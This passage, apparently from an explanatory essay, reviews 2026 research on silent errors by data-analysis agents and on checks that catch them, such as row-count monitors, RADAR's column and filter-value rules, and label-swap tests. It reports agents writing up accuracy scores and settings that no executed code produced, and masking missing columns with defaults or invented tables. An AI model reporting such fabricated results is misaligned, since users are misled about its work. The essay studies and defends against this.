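The 41% is not a rate of invented functions either, because the category includes at least one failure that involved none. In that case, a merger model, the agent did the arithmetic in Python and wrote fixed numbers into the spreadsheet where the user needed working formulas. The paper nevertheless comes close to presenting the 41% as a rate of invented functions, since it describes inventing a plausible function and then patching the symptom as a pattern that recurs across the whole category.

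Some of the benchmark's results also support Willison's view. About 11% of the agents' terminal commands failed, and `KeyError` and `TypeError` made up nearly half of those failures. The agents recovered from most of their failed tool calls, which included these commands, within the same run.

*DSAEval* (2026) describes models inventing details at a later stage, when they write up their results. The benchmark tested 13 models on 641 data-science problems. Each model worked in a notebook for up to 20 steps and then summarized its findings. In the failed runs they read, the researchers found reports with accuracy scores, settings and other details that no executed code had produced.

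*DSAEval* also found many runs in which the code used invented or outdated library functions. The agents responded with small edits that missed the cause, so the analysis never reached its final stages. This failure could lead to made-up results, since an agent whose code never works has no real number to report. But *DSAEval* doesn't count either failure or say how often they occurred together. The inspection also concentrated on image and text problems, and agents did better on tables.

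The benchmark uses language models as judges, partly to decide whether a report matches its code. One published judgement suggests that they are not fully reliable at this. The judge marks a forecasting report as inconsistent on the grounds that the code did not produce its error figures, but then states that the code did calculate them and that they only differ from the reference answer.

*DSAEval* proposes tracing every reported number back to an actual computation. Ordinary software could do much of this by comparing the numbers in the report with the notebook's output. That would catch an invented accuracy score but not the invented trial results for eblasakimab, because the agent put those results in its code and the code output them.

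### How many silent errors begin with a nonexistent name

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count of silent errors. It examines DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly verifies its own work, on 1,054 tasks from three data-analysis benchmarks. The agent scored zero on 580 tasks, and in 405 of those runs (70%) it delivered a normal-looking result with no sign that anything had gone wrong. The audit covered only runs that scored zero, so it leaves out partly wrong answers that earned partial credit.

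In one case the task was to place two top-five rankings side by side. The agent merged them without saying which rows belonged together, so the software paired every row of one with every row of the other:

$$5 \times 5 = 25$$

The resulting 25-row table looked tidy, but most of its pairings were meaningless. In another case, a join kept only the years present in both tables and dropped one year without warning. Neither mistake involves a nonexistent name.

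Yan and colleagues group the silent errors by the agent's main fault: selecting the wrong data, transforming it badly, miscalculating, returning the wrong output or making something up. A missing column could lead to several of these faults, so we can't tell from the audit how many of the 405 errors began with a missing column.

The figures from Site and colleagues put a rough upper limit on the share of wrong answers that began with a nonexistent name. If at least four in five wrong answers came from questions where the first program ran, then at most one in five began with an exception that the pipeline could detect. Nonexistent names cause only some exceptions, so their share must be smaller. My guess is well under a tenth, but no published count establishes the figure.

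That limit leaves out cases where the code hides the missing column by using a default or catching the exception. Measuring those would mean recording every exception inside the program, including the ones it catches, and every default it uses.

### Checks on the table after each step

Since these programs raise no exception, software has to look for signs of trouble in the data. Najpande, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *QUIETT*, describe a system that cleans up a table once, before anyone asks a question about it. A model plans the steps and declares which columns each one reads and writes. Where the system has no built-in operation for a step, a model writes pandas code for it, and the software checks the result. A minimal version of the checks might look like this:

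```python
def find_problems(before, after, declared, may_change_rows):
    problems = []
    for col in declared:
        if col not in after:
            problems.append(f'{col} is missing')
        elif after[col].isna().all():
            problems.append(f'{col} has no values')
    if len(after) != len(before) and not may_change_rows:
        problems.append('the number of rows changed')
    return problems
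```

The code must produce the declared columns, add no column whose values are all missing, and keep the same number of rows unless the step is meant to change it, as in filtering. If a check fails, the model gets the error and up to two more attempts.

On the five orders, these checks would catch `df.reindex(columns=['region', 'revenue'])`, which creates a `revenue` column with no values. They would miss `df.get('revenue', 0)`, because it returns zero in place of the missing column, and zero doesn't count as a missing value.

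If every attempt fails, the system keeps the original values and moves on to the next step. This is fairly safe when the step only tidies dates. If the step was meant to set a returned order to zero, keeping the original value has the same effect as deleting that line of code.

Najpande and colleagues don't report how the system performs without the three checks, so the value of the checks is unknown. The system as a whole made answers worse on 9% of ordinary web tables and 7% of hierarchical ones, mainly because some cells hold several values that are hard to split cleanly. Even when a cell is split badly, every column can still be present, filled and the right length.

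Khurana (2026), in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, uses thresholds instead of exact rules. The system, ADP-MA, builds a chain of pandas steps and runs a monitor after each one. The monitor follows fixed rules and makes no calls to a model, so it adds almost no cost. These are its rules for changes in the data:

| Change in one step | Warning | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Rows lost | 30% | 90% |
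| Rows gained | 500% | None |
| Rise in the share of missing values | 20 percentage points | None |

Khurana's main example is a merge that pairs every row of one table with every row of the other. The result is a valid table with plausible column names, so a model may fail to detect the error when it reads its own output, but the row count reveals the error.

The threshold for growth is high, however. The merged rankings went from 5 rows to 25, an increase of 400%, which would not trigger a warning if the rule measures the increase. Smaller merge errors are further out of reach. Suppose a second table lists the managers of each region, and region N has two:

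```python
managers = pd.DataFrame({'region': ['N', 'N', 'S'],
                         'manager': ['A', 'B', 'C']})
merged = df.merge(managers, on='region')
print(merged.groupby('region')['rev_usd'].sum())
```

```
region
N    800
S    300
Name: rev_usd, dtype: int64
```

Each order from region N now appears twice, so the region's total doubles from 400 to 800. The table has grown by 40%, from five rows to seven. A check that the merge adds no rows would catch the error. So would the pandas argument `validate='many_to_one'`, which makes `merge` raise an exception if a region appears more than once in the second table.

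Thresholds for lost rows can flag correct code. Selecting region S keeps three of the five orders, a loss of 40%, so a correct filter triggers a warning. Khurana set the critical level at 90% because, in 30 development tasks, later steps always went wrong when more rows than that were lost. But code that answers a question about one customer in a table of a million orders has to discard far more than 90% of the rows.

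### Rejecting unknown columns and filter values

Yan and colleagues' own system, RADAR, compares each operation with what the software has already observed about the data. The agent submits SQL queries along with a list of the tables they use, and the software can reject a query before it runs. (The agent can also run Python, but the paper describes these checks only for SQL.)

One check rejects any column name that is neither in the input tables nor defined by the query. If the orders table has a `rev_usd` column but no `revenue` column, the check would reject a query for `AVG(revenue)`. It would accept a query that calculates `AVG(rev_usd) AS revenue` and then sorts by `revenue`, because the query defines that name. A database would normally raise an error for an unknown column anyway, so this check mainly makes the feedback more useful.

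The check on filter values catches mistakes that a database doesn't report as errors. If a query counts orders where `region = 'North'` and no row has that value, the database returns 0, which looks like a valid answer.

Rejecting every value that the software hasn't seen would be a mistake, though. A preview of the first two orders shows only region N, yet a filter for S is perfectly valid. RADAR therefore rejects an absent value only if it has a complete list of the values in that column. The condition for table $T$ and text column $c$ is:

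$$0 < d_{T,c} \le \tau \quad \text{and} \quad |L_{T,c}| = |\text{set}(L_{T,c})| = d_{T,c}$$

Here $d_{T,c}$ is the number of distinct non-missing values in the column, $L_{T,c}$ is the list that an earlier inspection returned, and $\tau$ is the largest number of values the system will list. The second part requires the list to have exactly $d_{T,c}$ entries and no duplicates, so the list must be complete.

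For `region`, the inspection returns the complete list of distinct values, N and S, so RADAR would reject `'North'` and show the agent both values. A column of customer names could easily have more than $\tau$ distinct values, and then RADAR would let the query through.

The rule can also block legitimate queries. If a user asks how many orders came from region W and there were none, the correct answer is 0, but the rule rejects the query because W doesn't appear in the data. The agent then has to work out the answer from the rejection message.

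RADAR rejects a merge of two multi-row tables, like the one in the rankings task, until the agent either specifies how to pair the rows or confirms that the merge should produce every combination. When a filter or join runs but returns nothing, RADAR only reports what it found in the relevant columns and leaves the decision to the agent, because an empty result may be correct.

### What still gets through

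Yan and colleagues ran RADAR on the same 1,054 tasks as DS-STAR, with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They also tested versions with parts switched off:

| System | Silent errors |
|---|---|
| DS-STAR | 405 |
| RADAR | 289 |
| RADAR without its checks, feedback and automatic repair | 377 |
| RADAR without its initial search of the data | 409 |

RADAR made 28.6% fewer silent errors than DS-STAR. Runs that delivered nothing also fell, from 84 to 24, so RADAR didn't reduce silent errors by refusing to answer. Switching off the checks added 88 silent errors, but that version also lost the feedback and repair, so the rules for columns and filter values may account for only a small part of the difference. Finding and reading the right data at the start mattered at least as much.

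Wrong transformations, such as bad merges, fell from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%, but wrong scope or selection fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A rule can detect a merge that has no pairing condition, but it can't detect that the code used the wrong one of two real columns. Even with every part switched on, 27% of the tasks ended in a silent error.

A pipeline can also test whether an answer depends on the data at all. It runs the program again on an altered copy of the table, chosen so that the correct answer has to change. Swapping the labels N and S in the five orders should change the answer from N to S:

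| Program | Original table | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Averages `rev_usd` | N | S |
| Uses zero for the missing `revenue` | N | N |
| Averages a made-up table | S | S |
| Averages `order_id` | S | N |

The second and third programs give the same answer both times, which exposes the default value and the made-up table. The last program passes the test because its answer depends on the data, though on the wrong column.
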